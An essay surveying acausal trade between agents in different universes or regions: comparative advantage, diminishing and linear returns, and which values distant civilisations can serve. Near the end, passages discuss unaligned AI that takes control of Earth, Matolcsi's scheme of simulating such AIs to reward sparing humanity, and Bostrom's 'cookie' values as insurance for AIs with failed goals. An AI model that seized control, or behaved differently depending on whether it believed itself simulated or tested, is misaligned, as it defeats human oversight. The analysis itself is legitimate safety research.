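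Suppose t tons of steel yield t² items. Alone, each monarch gets 10,000 of their favourite. If both divide their steel evenly, each item gets 50 tons in each universe, which yields 2,500 per universe and 5,000 in total. Splitting the steel was harmless in the original case, but here it halves what each monarch gets. If each monarch instead made only the other's favourite, they would both get 10,000 again, the same as without trade.

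An initial difference in skill would change this. Suppose the queen is twice as good at making staples as paperclips, and the king is twice as good at making paperclips as staples. A complete swap then gives each of them 20,000. If each spends only half their steel on the other's item, each gets 2,500 + 5,000 = 7,500, which is worse than no cooperation. With increasing returns, partial cooperation can leave agents worse off even when full cooperation would benefit them. Oesterheld notes that the initial difference may well be the reverse, since a queen who loves paperclips has probably had more practice at making them.

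Increasing returns can also make cooperation useful to agents who share the same goals. Oesterheld imagines agents who each want several things, such as knowledge, fun, happiness and technology. Under the t² rule, four agents who each spread a hundred tons evenly over all four goals produce a total of 2,500 units of each. If each agent picks a different goal, they produce 10,000 units of each. Identical reasoners in identical positions can't reason their way to different choices, but if there are many of them, they can each choose at random and end up with roughly equal numbers on each goal.

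### A universe full of diamonds

The LessWrong post that expects universes to specialise describes an extreme case of comparative advantage. It argues that if acausal trade goes well, our universe will mostly contain "diamonds", a stand-in for whatever it is best at producing relative to other universes. An advanced civilisation would simulate other universes to learn what cooperative agents there value, then work out which good its own universe should supply. Its inhabitants might not want diamonds, but they would produce them because the same policy leads agents in other universes to make what the inhabitants do want, where conditions suit it better, whether or not those agents want diamonds themselves.

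With many universes, few will need to divide their resources between X and Y, although A had to do so in the two-region example for both owners to gain. Suppose two universes each make some X and some Y, but give up different amounts of Y for each X. They could shift production as A and B did and get more of both goods. So if each universe's rate is constant and no further gain is possible, only universes with exactly the same rate can be making both goods. Those that give up less Y per X make only X, and those that give up more make only Y.

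The author expects exceptions, since some people may value variety within a universe, and different parts of a universe may suit different goods. The argument also covers only people whose utility is linear beyond some low threshold. If a tenth of all universes are far better than the rest at making most goods, the other nine tenths might mostly serve unusual wants, such as wanting a whole small universe used in a particular way.

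The experts the author consulted didn't find the idea surprising. DiGiovanni thought that people working on acausal trade already accepted it, or at least regarded production by comparative advantage as "sort of the baseline policy", though other economic considerations might justify departing from it. Cooper expected some value systems to want diversity within each universe, which might take few resources to provide. Another expert hadn't fully considered the question. These were off-the-cuff replies to a short argument, so they show that the idea is familiar but not that anyone has checked it.

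The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the gain is astronomical. The gain would be that large if c, the number of units of a stranger's good that a region can make for each unit of its owner's good, were astronomically large. Nobody has estimated c for any pair of universes, and the post doesn't name a real good that could take the place of diamonds. One reader suggested that our universe might have an unusually high density of independently evolved intelligent species, but that is also a guess.

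### Whether agents are best at serving themselves

These gains require enough agents to live in places poorly suited to their own goals, but there are reasons to expect most agents to live in places that suit them. An agent's surroundings help shape its values, so agents may come to love what their region has in abundance. They also practise what they love and understand their own wishes better than a stranger's. If these tendencies are strong, most owners are like those with swapped tastes, and the best policy is for each to carry on as before.

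Oesterheld doesn't think agents will usually have a strong advantage at serving their own goals, at least in our present situation. His main reason is that people with very different goals need many of the same things to achieve them. Almost everyone who wants to change society seeks money and political influence, which can later serve other purposes. His example is Donald Trump, who maximised his personal wealth for a long time and then used it and his fame to become president, which allowed him to pursue all kinds of goals.

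This reply weakens the objection but doesn't restore the gains from trade that the objection removes. If money and influence serve every goal equally well, an agent is equally good at helping itself and helping others. Both ratios in the test are then close to 1, as they were for the original monarchs. Comparative advantage produces a surplus only if agents are relatively better at serving someone else's goals, and flexible resources don't make them so. They only ensure that an agent can take such an opportunity if it finds one.

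Large differences in physical law are a better answer. Evolution adapts creatures to the surface of a planet, and there is no obvious reason why their considered values should match what their universe's physics makes easiest to produce on the scale of galaxies. The mismatch also doesn't have to be universal. If nine in ten owners already live where what they value is easiest to produce, the tenth can still gain by cooperating with others who don't, as an X-lover in a region like A could with a Y-lover in a region like B. The surplus is then smaller and goes mainly to those whose values don't match their surroundings.

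### Markets and summed utility

The specialisation post also raises a doubt about the whole approach. Instead of trading, cooperating agents might adopt and maximise one compromise utility function. In that case comparative advantage may not matter, especially if the function is roughly linear.

But comparative advantage doesn't depend on trade. In *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, the LessWrong user johnswentworth imagines a dictator who owns both industries, bananas and construction, on a small archipelago under a complete embargo. The dictator wants to build as much as possible but has to feed the builders. Even without trade, the best plan is to grow the bananas using the islands and workers that give up the least construction by doing so. A dictator who owned both A and B and needed 240 Y would likewise have B make only X and split A's resources 60 to 40.

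johnswentworth states the general rule in a comment on the post. When no good can be increased without reducing another, the goods have implicit prices, which measure how much of one the whole system gives up for a little more of another. Each producer should make whatever is worth most at those prices. When A divides its resources between the two goods, an X is worth 1.5 Y. B can make either 2 X, worth 3 Y, or a single Y, so it makes X. A can make both goods because the 4 X or 6 Y it could produce are worth the same. The rule assumes that returns don't increase with scale, so it can fail in cases like the Ever-improving Monarchs.

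The weights in a compromise utility function play the same role as these prices, so agents who maximise a weighted sum will also specialise. But maximising the sum may not leave everyone better off. Suppose an X counts for w times as much as a Y. If w is between 0.5 and 1.5, A makes only Y and B makes only X, for a total of 200 X and 600 Y. A's owner then has half of the 400 X they had without any compromise. If w is above 1.5, both regions make only X and B's owner gets nothing. If w is below 0.5, both make only Y. Both owners can gain only if w is exactly 1.5, but then the sum is the same however A divides its resources, so the owners must agree separately on the division. Oesterheld finds the same problem in the cake game, where no set of weights reliably benefits all three players once they know who owns what.

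If each agent favours its own values, the agents use different weights and miss some of the gains. Treutlein would instead use bargaining theory to choose the outcome first, then derive the weights from it. He objects to putting all utility functions on a common scale, for instance by giving each the same variance, and adding them up. In one of his examples, this leads to a compromise in which one player goes from 0 to −1 while the other gains 3. The second player can't compensate the first, who would therefore do better to stay out.

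Agents who don't yet know their circumstances can all accept maximising the simple sum of their utilities. In another of Oesterheld's games, two agents will each receive two buttons tomorrow and may press only one. One button gives cake to the agent who presses it, and the other gives the other agent 20 percent more. The machine makes a single flavour, but the agents don't yet know which. The first agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite taste. If both flavours are equally likely and each agent always serves itself, each has an expected utility of 1.5 (counting a portion of the less-liked flavour as 1). Maximising the sum sends all the cake to whoever prefers the flavour, which gives each an expected 2.2. If the machine turns out to make vanilla, the first agent gets nothing and would like to withdraw, so Oesterheld thinks that agents should commit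 before they learn such things. He doubts that anyone could learn enough about a whole multiverse to change the weights in the sum much.

Large numbers also help, even when everyone knows everything. Oesterheld suspects that suitable weights exist as long as a small change in them causes only a small change in what each agent expects to get. Suppose there are very many universes of equal size, and each can make 1 X or t Y, where t is spread evenly between 0 and 2. In every type of universe, half the owners want X and half want Y. If all owners make the good they want, the averages are 0.5 X and 0.5 Y per universe. If they all maximise a sum in which an X counts for 1.2 times as much as a Y, universes with t below 1.2 make X and the others make Y, and the averages rise to 0.6 X and 0.64 Y. Both sides gain at any weight between 1 and about 1.41, because a slight change in the weight switches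 only a few universes from one good to the other. In the two-region example, it could switch the whole of A.

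## Diminishing and linear returns to resources

Owners of identical regions can still gain from trade if one of them soon runs out of worthwhile things to do in their own region. For example, Oesterheld's suffering reducer could add only 1 to her own value or 100 to that of others.

She can have reason to switch to helping others while her own work would still prevent many cases of suffering. Suppose she deals with the easiest cases first, preventing 1,000 in her first year and half as many each year after that. She would prevent 125 in the fourth year, about 62 in the fifth and only about one in the eleventh. If a prevented case is worth 1 and a year spent helping others is always worth 100 to one other agent, then by Oesterheld's rule for the symmetric case she should switch at the start of the fifth year.

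Someone who wants to get rid of something gets diminishing returns from resources as her region runs short of it. She still cares about the last case as much as the first. Someone who wants to create happiness doesn't face this limit, since any spare matter and energy can support more of it. Agents who want to get rid of something are therefore likely to have spare resources sooner than agents who want to create something, and they can gain from trade as long as other regions still contain what they dislike.

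Other agents run out of uses for resources because their values are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources fully satisfies them. But satiable values alone don't make an agent willing to trade.

### One satisfied region or two

Two regions each hold 100 units of resources. S, who controls the first, wants 1 unit spent on a nature reserve in each region and nothing else. L, who controls the second, wants as many computers as possible, wherever they are, and values each one as much as the last. Without trade, S builds one reserve and has 99 units left, while L spends all 100 units on computers.

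If L also builds a reserve, it has 99 units left for computers in its own region. S can put its 99 spare units into computers too, which gives L 198 in total, and S then has two satisfied regions instead of one. The regions are equally good at making everything, and nobody has designed a hybrid, so the whole gain comes from the difference in returns.

Any contribution from S above 1 unit makes both S and L better off. In the example with goods X and Y, each possible division favoured one owner at the other's expense. Here, S has no other use for the 99 units, so it is just as happy giving all of them as giving 2. The only Pareto optimal outcome is therefore the one in which L gets all 99, even though S gets only 1 in return.

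Small changes to S's wish remove its reason to trade. If S wants a total of 1 unit spent on a reserve, no matter where, it can build that reserve at home, and a second adds nothing. The same is true if S cares only about a reserve in its own region, which would make its values parochial. In both cases L would still like S's 99 spare units but has nothing to offer for them. The two cases differ slightly if each reserve has an independent 10 percent chance of failing. An S that wants one reserve anywhere can then raise its chance of success from 90 to 99 percent by getting L to build another, while an S that wants one at home still gains nothing from L's.

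An S that wants 150 units of reserves in total but can build only 100 still can't gain from L, because each additional unit for one is a unit less for the other, as it was for the paperclip and staple monarchs. Diminishing returns create a surplus between these two owners only if returns diminish separately in each region. Likewise, in Treutlein's example, Bob and Alice would have had nothing to trade if Bob's returns had diminished with the total spent on his goals across both regions.

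When there are many regions, the gains depend on how many each side owns. The table assumes that every region has 100 units and that each owner is like either S or L.

| Share of regions that S owners control | Regions with a reserve, without and with trade | Average units per region for L, without and with trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% → 100% | 99 → 99 |
| 10% | 10% → 100% | 90 → 99 |
| 50% | 50% → 100% | 50 → 99 |
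| 90% | 90% → 100% | 10 → 99 |

The rarer type multiplies its value by a larger factor. S owners can get everything they want through trade as long as they own at least the share of resources their wishes would use up, which here is 1 percent. L owners gain a lot only if much of the universe belongs to people who don't need it. Many different satiable wishes can together use up the resources that L owners would otherwise gain. Suppose L owners control half the regions, and fifty kinds of S owner control 1 percent each. If each kind wants its own sort of monument in every region, the monuments take up half of everything and the L owners gain nothing.

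The most extreme case of diminishing returns is a value that a single instance anywhere would satisfy. For example, someone may want a proof of a certain theorem to exist and not care who finds it. If each of 1,000 regions has an independent 1 percent chance of finding it, the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000, and smaller still in a larger universe. Such a person can hardly gain from anyone's help and may be able to give away almost all of their region's resources. Oesterheld's mathematicians are close to this extreme, since they want many theorems but need only one proof of each.

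### Who keeps the surplus

L got nearly all the spare resources in the example above because S didn't mind giving them up. *Universes can specialize* describes a case in which competition gives the surplus to the agent with the cheap request. Alice wants one particular QR code to exist somewhere in a universe. Suppose the code costs 0.001 units to make and she would pay up to 50. An owner in that universe might hope to charge her nearly 50, but other owners there could make the code just as easily, and they would undercut each other until the price barely covered the cost. Alice would then keep almost all the surplus.

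If this is right, satiable values that need very little in each universe could be met almost everywhere using hardly any resources, and linear agents would gain almost nothing by serving them. But the argument only works if several owners can each supply what Alice wants. If one owner controls the whole universe, or if Alice wants a code in every owner's region, no owner can undercut another. L was the only owner of the second region, so competition couldn't have forced L to build S's reserve without gaining from it.

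It also assumes that the sellers decide independently. If ten sellers reason alike, each should expect the others to ask for the same amount it does. If all ask for 50 units and Alice picks one at random, each can expect about 5, whereas none gains anything if they all ask only for their costs. The correlation that makes acausal trade possible could therefore keep the price high, although buyers who reason alike could refuse to pay it. There may not be a price at all if everyone maximises a compromise utility function, as the post's author acknowledges. Someone would then make the code because it does more good than anything else they could do with 0.001 units.

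The price matters to Alice only if she wants something besides the reserve, because a buyer with only satiable wishes has no reason to insist on a low price. If ten owners shared L's region and competed to build the reserve, they would drive the price down to 1 unit. None of them would gain anything, and S would be left with 98 units it had no use for.

### Concave values in a large world

Many people have no sharp point at which they have had enough. Their returns diminish smoothly without ever reaching zero, so their utility is concave. If their returns diminish with the total amount of what they value across the whole universe, that total can be so large that anything they add barely changes their marginal returns. They would then behave almost as if their values were linear.

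Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the number of happy lives. If there are no others, adding 200 lives is worth about 1.41 times as much to them as adding 100. If 10^12 happy lives exist regardless of what this person does, adding 200 is worth twice as much as adding 100, to within one part in ten billion. The utility curve still bends, but it is almost straight over the small range that this person can affect.

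Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* applies this reasoning to moral views that set an upper limit on how valuable the universe can be. According to leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, which may be infinite and probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity can make only a minute difference to the total value of the universe, so people with these views should treat value as linear in humanity's resources.

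This only works if the curve is smooth. Someone who wants at least a million happy lives to exist, and doesn't care about any beyond that, is indifferent between adding 100 and adding 200 to a world they know already has 10^12. But suppose the threshold is 10^12 and the number of existing lives is equally likely to be anything from zero to 2 × 10^12. Then adding 100 lives raises the probability of reaching the threshold by 5 × 10^−11, and adding 200 raises it by twice as much. Uncertainty about distant regions can therefore make even an all-or-nothing value linear in practice.

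Average utilitarianism, which judges a world by the average welfare of everyone in it, falls outside Treutlein's proof and looks very different from a linear view. But Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that it comes to agree with a linear view when there is a large enough background population, meaning people and animals whose existence and welfare don't depend on the choice at hand. If Z background lives have an average welfare of c, adding n lives with a welfare of w raises the average by

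n × (w − c)/(Z + n).

When Z is much larger than n, this is very nearly n × (w − c)/Z, which is proportional to n. In effect, each new life counts for its welfare minus c. Critical-level utilitarianism adds up welfare in this way, with c as the critical level.

Tarsney and Thomas start from a world of ten billion people, each with a welfare of 1. One option is to raise everyone to 2, and the other is to create n more people with a welfare of 1.5. An average utilitarian prefers the first option however large n is, because the second can never bring the average above 1.5. The preference reverses if there are also 10^20 background lives with an average welfare of zero and n is a hundred billion. Neither option then changes the population size by much, and the second adds fifteen times as much welfare as the first.

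Life on Earth alone may provide a large background. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. They assume that a hundred billion were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year, and they consider both figures very conservative. They ask how much present welfare an average utilitarian should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10^17 future lives. In their example, the catastrophe has a 50 percent probability. Average welfare is 1 for the ten billion people alive now, 2 for the future lives and 0 for the background. With no background, reducing the risk by one in a hundred million justifies giving up about 0.00000002 units of each present person's welfare. With 10^13 background lives it justifies giving up 0.00004 units, and with 10^20 it justifies 0.2, the same as for someone who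 cares about total welfare. The two views fully agree only when the background is larger than the population at stake.

This makes it easier to include average utilitarians in a compromise, but others can't help them without estimating c. If a helper assumes that c is zero and creates people with a welfare of 5 when c is actually 8, an average utilitarian will think the helper has made things worse. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that c is close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative, if most background lives belong to small animals. If most belong to advanced alien civilisations, they think c could have almost any value.

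The results cover many other views, including several egalitarian ones, but one view does not become linear. It ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies the weight each person gets by the same fraction at each step up. Suppose the weight falls by 1 percent per step and everyone in the background has a welfare of 100. Once the background contains a little over 1,100 people, adding two people with a welfare of 99 is better on this view than adding one with 98 and one with 1,000, because the person with 1,000 ranks above everyone else and gets almost no weight.

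Acausal trade poses a problem for the argument from large worlds, which assumes that an agent's choice makes little difference to the total. In an acausal trade, the agent also has to consider what its choice indicates about everyone who reasons similarly, and together their choices can make a large difference. Suppose that 10^12 happy lives exist anyway and that ten billion agents who reason similarly each add 100 more. Together they double the total. If each adds 200 instead, their combined contribution is worth only about 1.77 times as much to the person with square-root values. A larger world doesn't solve this problem if such agents make up the same share of it.

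Diminishing returns then matter most to people who want more than one thing. Someone with diminishing returns to the total number of temples and to the total number of libraries might see that one more library would do slightly more good than one more temple. But if everyone who reasons alike builds only libraries, the universe may end up with too few temples. The correlation between agents' decisions makes little difference when they take gambles with independent outcomes. If ten billion agents each take a 50% chance of saving 250 lives, they will almost certainly save an average of about 125 each, so even an agent with diminishing returns to the total should prefer this to each agent saving 100 for certain.

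*No Easy Eutopia* also considers values that set a limit on the value of the difference humanity makes, rather than on the value of the whole universe. These values have diminishing returns however large the universe is. Someone who counts only what their own civilisation contributes gains nothing from what others build, like an S that wants a reserve only at home. But someone who applies the same limit to each civilisation separately and adds up the results can gain a lot, like the original S.

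Forethought thinks limits on the difference one makes face serious problems. For example, they can lead a person to reject an option that is at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given level of total goodness.

### Separability

Separability is a more direct argument for linear values. A view is separable if the value of doing good in one place doesn't depend on how much good exists elsewhere. Forethought notes in its work on moral public goods that, given some standard technical axioms, a view is separable across space and time only if it is linear in the number of people at a given level of wellbeing.

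If someone values happy lives by the square root of their total number, their best choice can depend on lives they can't affect. Suppose they can either add 100 happy lives for certain or take an even chance of adding 250. If nobody else exists, they should take the certain 100, because √100 = 10 is more than the gamble's expected value of √250 / 2 ≈ 7.9. If they learn that 10^12 happy lives exist in some unreachable galaxy, they should take the gamble. Many people find it hard to believe that such a discovery could matter to the choice. Tarsney and Thomas mention a similar intuition, that the welfare of ancient humans can't be relevant to decisions today.

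S's wish for a reserve in each region is separable between regions, because a reserve in L's region is worth the same to S whether or not S has one at home. The wish is not separable within a region, where the value of a reserve depends on whether another already exists. This would be hard to defend if the boundary between the regions were arbitrary, because S would have to decide whether it still wanted two reserves after a single civilisation had taken over both regions. Wishes tied to a natural unit, such as a wish for every intelligent species to keep its home planet, are easier to defend.

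Linear values have implications that many people find just as hard to accept. *No Easy Eutopia* compares a guaranteed utopia that never spreads beyond the solar system with a 0.001 percent chance of a nearly ideal future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is far better, because humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, and a 0.001 percent chance of using them all well is worth as much as the certainty of using 200,000 well. Forethought treats this implication as one of the main reasons to think that value has an upper limit. The argument from separability may show that linear values are more coherent than S's, but it doesn't show that most agents will hold them.

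### Whether linear values will control most resources

Forethought gives two further reasons to expect linear values to direct most spending, whether or not they are the most common. The first concerns people who have both kinds of preference. In one example, a person gets diminishing returns from basic goods such as food and shelter, and linear returns from simulations of themselves. The first $400 is better spent on basic goods, and every dollar after that on simulations. Basic goods take 4 percent of the budget for someone with $10,000. They still cost only $400 for someone with $100 trillion, so nearly all of that person's money goes to simulations.

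The second reason concerns trade between people with different attitudes to risk. Suppose that two people each own 10 units near home and a claim to 40 units in a distant galaxy. The claim has an even chance of being worthless, because somebody else may already be there. One owner has no use for more than 20 units, and the other has linear returns. The satiable owner can swap the distant claim for the linear owner's 10 nearby units and be sure of having 20, instead of facing an even chance of having only 10. The linear owner's expected holdings rise from 30 units to 40. Both prefer the swap, but the satiable owner's share of the expected total falls from a half to a third. Forethought expects people with diminishing returns to trade away most of their resources in this way.

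*Universes can specialize* suggests an acausal version of such deals. Before they know how things will turn out, agents could agree that risk-averse values would get less variable outcomes, while scope-sensitive values that tolerate risk would get more variable outcomes, with a higher average in return.

Forethought is very unsure what people's preferences will look like in the long run, but it describes a pattern that would stop linear preferences from taking over. A person might divide every budget between their goals in the same shares, however rich they became, as if the goals were two parties that always struck the same bargain. Spending today looks somewhat like this, since people who learn that some charities are far more effective than they believed rarely give a much larger share of their income.

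If linear owners end up with most resources, they can gain little from satiable ones. In the table above, linear owners gain only a tenth, going from 90 to 99 units per region, while the S owners get ten times as many reserves. Trade within a civilisation could also use up much of the surplus before any acausal trade. If S sells its 99 spare units to a linear neighbour in return for protection, it has nothing left to offer L for a reserve elsewhere. A cautious S would keep enough to trade for the reserves it wants in other regions.

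### Humans and AI systems in other branches

A 2024 debate on LessWrong concerned a trade between satiable human values and the linear values of an AI system. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches that can no longer affect each other. Humans may keep control of advanced AI in some branches and lose it in others to a system with its own goals, such as making paperclips. Some people would gladly give up a few planets in a branch where humanity controls many galaxies if this saved the people on Earth in a branch where the AI had won.

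Matolcsi (2024), in *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI*, proposes a way for the surviving humans to reward an AI for sparing humanity. They would simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI, well enough that an AI that had just taken over couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation. The AI passes the test if it leaves the humans on Earth alive and free, and commits to keep doing so before it becomes capable enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. The simulators then give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, it gets at most a server to run on. A paperclip maximiser that spares Earth gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated, so it should cooperate if it thinks the probability of being in a simulation is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

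Matolcsi considers this basically the same as an acausal trade between branches, made possible by diminishing returns. The humans are in S's position, since they want one planet in every branch, and the paperclip maximiser is in L's. Matolcsi accepts that the deal is bad for total utilitarians, who would give up ten planets to save one. He supports it because part of his morality is not wanting his friends and their children to die, and he thinks people who share this concern could use their own resources for it.

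Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in an earlier post that decision theory wouldn't save humanity from an AI with alien goals. In the comments on that post, he conceded that trade between branches might work but raised several objections, which Matolcsi quotes. One is that the surviving humans may be too few to offer enough in trade. A person who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of success may be unsure about an outcome that is the same in nearly every branch. If success depends on 75 quantum events that each had an even chance of going the right way, only about one branch in 4 × 10^22 succeeds. Soares thinks that the survivors would then struggle to obtain even one star for humans in the branches that failed.

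The number of planets the survivors must give up depends heavily on the share of branches that succeed. At ten planets for each Earth, each successful branch would give up about 40 planets if a fifth of all branches succeeded, and 990 if one in a hundred did. Both numbers are negligible for a civilisation that controls many galaxies. If only one in 4 × 10^22 succeeded, even a single planet for each Earth would require 4 × 10^22 planets from every successful branch. Matolcsi doesn't believe that humanity's chances are that low. He also argues that the count could start from the world of 200 years ago, which leaves more time for branches to turn out differently. The people in many successful branches would then be different from those who exist today, and would have to care about an Earth full of strangers.

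Soares also doubts that the survivors could work out what to offer, because different AI systems would want different things, such as paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that his version avoids this problem because the simulators can watch what an AI does and give it the planets to use as it likes, with some restrictions, such as a ban on torture. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on the simulations being convincing.

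Another objection is that human values may have increasing returns to scale. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, just as two people can have more fun in the same room than in separate rooms. If so, the survivors should keep their planets together. The analogy is weak at this scale, because nobody can get to know more than a tiny fraction of the people in a single galaxy. But even if returns were exactly linear, the trade would be a bad one, because the ten planets given up would be worth more than the one gained. The deal makes sense only for people who value the first inhabited planet in a lost branch more than the last ten in a successful one.

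If the AI's goals are limited, the humans could ask for much more. An AI that wants only to survive, or to finish one large but bounded task, has little use for a whole universe. Matolcsi suggests promising such an AI certain survival if it hands power to a successor that shares human values, a 50 percent chance of survival if it only spares Earth, and at most a 25 percent chance if it does neither. Here the AI is the satiable party, so humans with linear values could gain almost everything it controls in return for leaving it a small place to live.

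## Values about distant regions

Because nobody can ship anything between regions, every trade described so far requires both owners to care about what happens in the other's region. *Universes can specialize* predicts that many people will care about goods in other universes. Whether a particular person does depends on what determines that person's values.

### What ties a value down

A distant civilisation cannot satisfy desires that concern only the person who has them, such as a desire to be comfortable, admired or free of pain. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, gives the artificial example of an AI that values only the paperclips it has itself caused to exist. Paperclips made by anyone else would have no value to this AI. A desire for many copies of oneself to exist is different, because a distant civilisation that knew the person well enough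 could run the simulations that Forethought describes.

Love of a country or a religion is usually tied to one particular group. A rough test for such a tie is whether the value still makes sense without any proper names in it. Oesterheld expects extraterrestrials to care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States, and they couldn't do anything for the United States anyway. Some values that sound general are also tied to a particular group. He quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that American social conservatives respect the authorities of their own tribe, not authority in general, and are glad when Iranians protest against theirs. A distant society that taught its citizens to obey its rulers would do nothing for these conservatives, though a distant society could do something for a person who wants all children, including extraterrestrial ones, to respect their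 parents.

Outsiders who could serve a group's values may not know those values exist. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* presumes that many agents know and understand simple views such as utilitarianism, but that few know any given parochial view.

Caring more about a particular time can make an agent more eager to trade. Bostrom imagines an AI that values things more the earlier they come into existence. It can't build anything in the past, so it would offer more to AI systems that arose before it did. If the extra amount it offers grows exponentially with each earlier year, the AI may become obsessed with partners from the first ages of the universe that are very unlikely to exist.

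Duties concern the agent's own conduct. Someone who wants only to never tell a lie gains nothing from other people's honesty. But Oesterheld points out that most people who refuse to kill also want fewer murders, and that many who avoid lying dislike it when others lie. A distant civilisation can serve these wishes by having less crime and more honesty. The duties may still limit what a person does in return, since someone who won't lie for their own benefit probably won't lie for a stranger's.

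Other values don't depend on where things happen. A person who wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs, gains as much from a happy life in another universe as from one next door. The same is true of the paperclip queen, as long as she doesn't need to make the paperclips herself.

### The Namuh-centrists

Values tied to a kind of being are harder to classify. Oesterheld imagines an intelligent species called the Namuhs, who live in a distant part of the multiverse and have art, science, humour and advanced research on decision theory. They are more inclined than humans to think about acausal cooperation, which should make them ideal partners. But they care only about Namuhs. No Namuh could live in our universe, because their bodies need slightly different laws of physics, and they don't care about simulated Namuhs or other approximations.

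No one in our universe can therefore do anything for them, however closely their decisions correlate with ours. If no other region could support Namuhs either, they have nothing to gain from acausal trade.

This result depends on both the Namuhs' narrow values and the physics of our universe. If Namuhs could live here, we could found a colony of them and look after it. We could also run simulated Namuhs on a computer if they cared about those.

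Oesterheld notes that preferences for one's own species are usually much milder. Most people care at least somewhat about other animals, and more about cats and dogs than about pigs and cows. A distant civilisation can help such people by treating its animals well, though this helps them less than it would if they cared about all species equally.

Some people favour humans because of a trait they think only humans or a few species have, such as consciousness, language, free will or the ability to recognise oneself in a mirror. Distant agents can serve these people's values wherever the trait occurs. If the Namuhs cared about all conscious beings and nothing else, they would care what happens to humans.

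A belief about where the trait occurs can still have the same effect as a narrow value. In another of Oesterheld's examples, Luca cares mainly about conscious experience and believes that computation alone can't produce it. He also believes that some universes run entirely on computable laws. Since he thinks nobody in them is conscious, he doesn't care what happens there, and their inhabitants can't do anything for him. Unlike a Namuh, Luca could come to care about these universes without changing his values, by revising his theory of consciousness.

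### Caring a little

Most people's values fall between the narrowness of the Namuhs and complete impartiality. Suppose an agent gives its own region a weight of 1 and every distant region the same smaller weight. Suppose also that many distant owners share its tastes and decide exactly as it does. Let D be the sum of the weights it gives to their regions.

If the agent gives up one unit of what it values at home, all these owners do the same, so its total loss is 1 + D. Suppose that other cooperators produce b units for it in return for each unit given up. This help arrives in distant regions, so when there are many of them it is worth about D × b. Cooperating therefore pays if

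b > 1 + 1/D.

If the distant regions together count for a tenth as much as home, D is 0.1 and strangers must be more than eleven times as good at producing what the agent wants. If the regions together count for as much as home, twice as good is enough. An agent that gives each region a thousandth of the weight it gives its own, but has a million counterparts, has a D of 1,000, so it should cooperate for almost any improvement.

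A mild preference for home therefore matters very little in a large universe, as long as the weight on each distant region doesn't fall as the number of regions rises. If someone always gives home at least half of the total weight, D can't exceed 1, however large the universe is.

### Near and far values

People may also want different things for distant places than for their own surroundings. Oesterheld expects that many people who favour legal cannabis would be uncomfortable if their spouse or daughter started smoking it regularly. He calls values about nearby things "near values" and values about distant things "far values".

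Only far values enter the trade, because each cooperator acts far away from those it benefits. Suppose two parents have one view about their own daughter using cannabis and another about cannabis laws in general. A civilisation in another universe that is deciding whether to legalise cannabis serves them best by following their view about the laws. Likewise, people on Earth don't need to know how extraterrestrials want their own friends to behave. Near values still affect how much an agent gives up, since it makes its sacrifices at home.

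Oesterheld bases the distinction on construal level theory, a psychological theory developed by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. It holds that people think concretely about things that seem near and abstractly about things that seem distant. An event can seem distant because it is far away in space or time, involves strangers, or is unlikely to happen. Distance doesn't always make people think abstractly, since someone watching a science-fiction film thinks about very distant things in concrete detail. If the different kinds of distance have similar effects, though, studies of how people think about the future or about strangers are some evidence of how they would think about aliens.

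Abstract thinking focuses on the central features of a situation. Oesterheld infers from this that far values are less fragile than near ones. This makes it easier to help a stranger, because getting some details wrong does less damage.

The experiments Oesterheld reviews don't settle which values would survive reflection, though some people think the gap between near and far values is a bias that reflection would remove. In several of the experiments, abstract thinking brought out people's moral views, while local pressures and lapses of self-control had more influence when people thought concretely. But this could also mean that people are more hypocritical when they think abstractly, and other studies link abstract thinking to overconfidence. Oesterheld warns that many agents may not want others to idealise the difference away for them.

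### Porous values

Some values are unusually easy for distant agents to satisfy. Bostrom calls a value porous if it concerns what happens throughout a large volume but needs only a small share of the resources in each part. He compares such a value to a sponge, which takes up a lot of space but leaves plenty of room inside. The earlier wish for one nature reserve in every region is porous, but a wish for just one reserve, in any region, is not.

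Bostrom wanted to use a value about distant regions as insurance in case people fail to give a powerful AI good goals. They could also make the AI want a "cookie" in every Hubble volume, a region roughly the size of the observable universe. A cookie is a small object, such as a particular one-megabyte file, that another superintelligence could make with very few resources. The AI can't make the distant cookies itself, so it would let alien AIs influence what it does at home in exchange for them. If some of the aliens have values friendly to humans, they may use that influence to help humanity.

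In his example, the AI ends up wanting paperclips as well as cookies. Leaving out a very small term, its utility is

U = U₁ × (1 + γ × U₂),

where U₁ is the number of paperclips, U₂ is the share of independently created alien AIs that have made a cookie, and γ is 0.1. The AI controls 10^11 galaxies. Suppose that no alien AI would make a cookie without a trade. Getting 1 percent of them to make one raises U₂ from 0 to 0.01, which multiplies the AI's utility by 1.001. The AI should therefore be willing to give up about a tenth of 1 percent of its galaxies, or 10^8.

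Bostrom puts the surplus at 10^9 galaxies, which is ten times what his formula implies. He then supposes that the aliens capture 1 percent of this surplus, that 1 percent of them have any human-friendly values, and that these values have 1 percent of the say in what those aliens do. Humans would then get a thousand galaxies on his figure and a hundred on the corrected one, and even a hundred is far more than people with satiable values need.

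Whether anyone will trade for a porous value depends heavily on its details. If an AI cares about the share of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, and only one volume in 10^200 contains a superintelligence, all the superintelligences together can hardly affect the AI's utility. If it cares instead about the share of superintelligences that make a cookie, they can gain influence by copying themselves, so Bostrom counts only AIs that arose independently.

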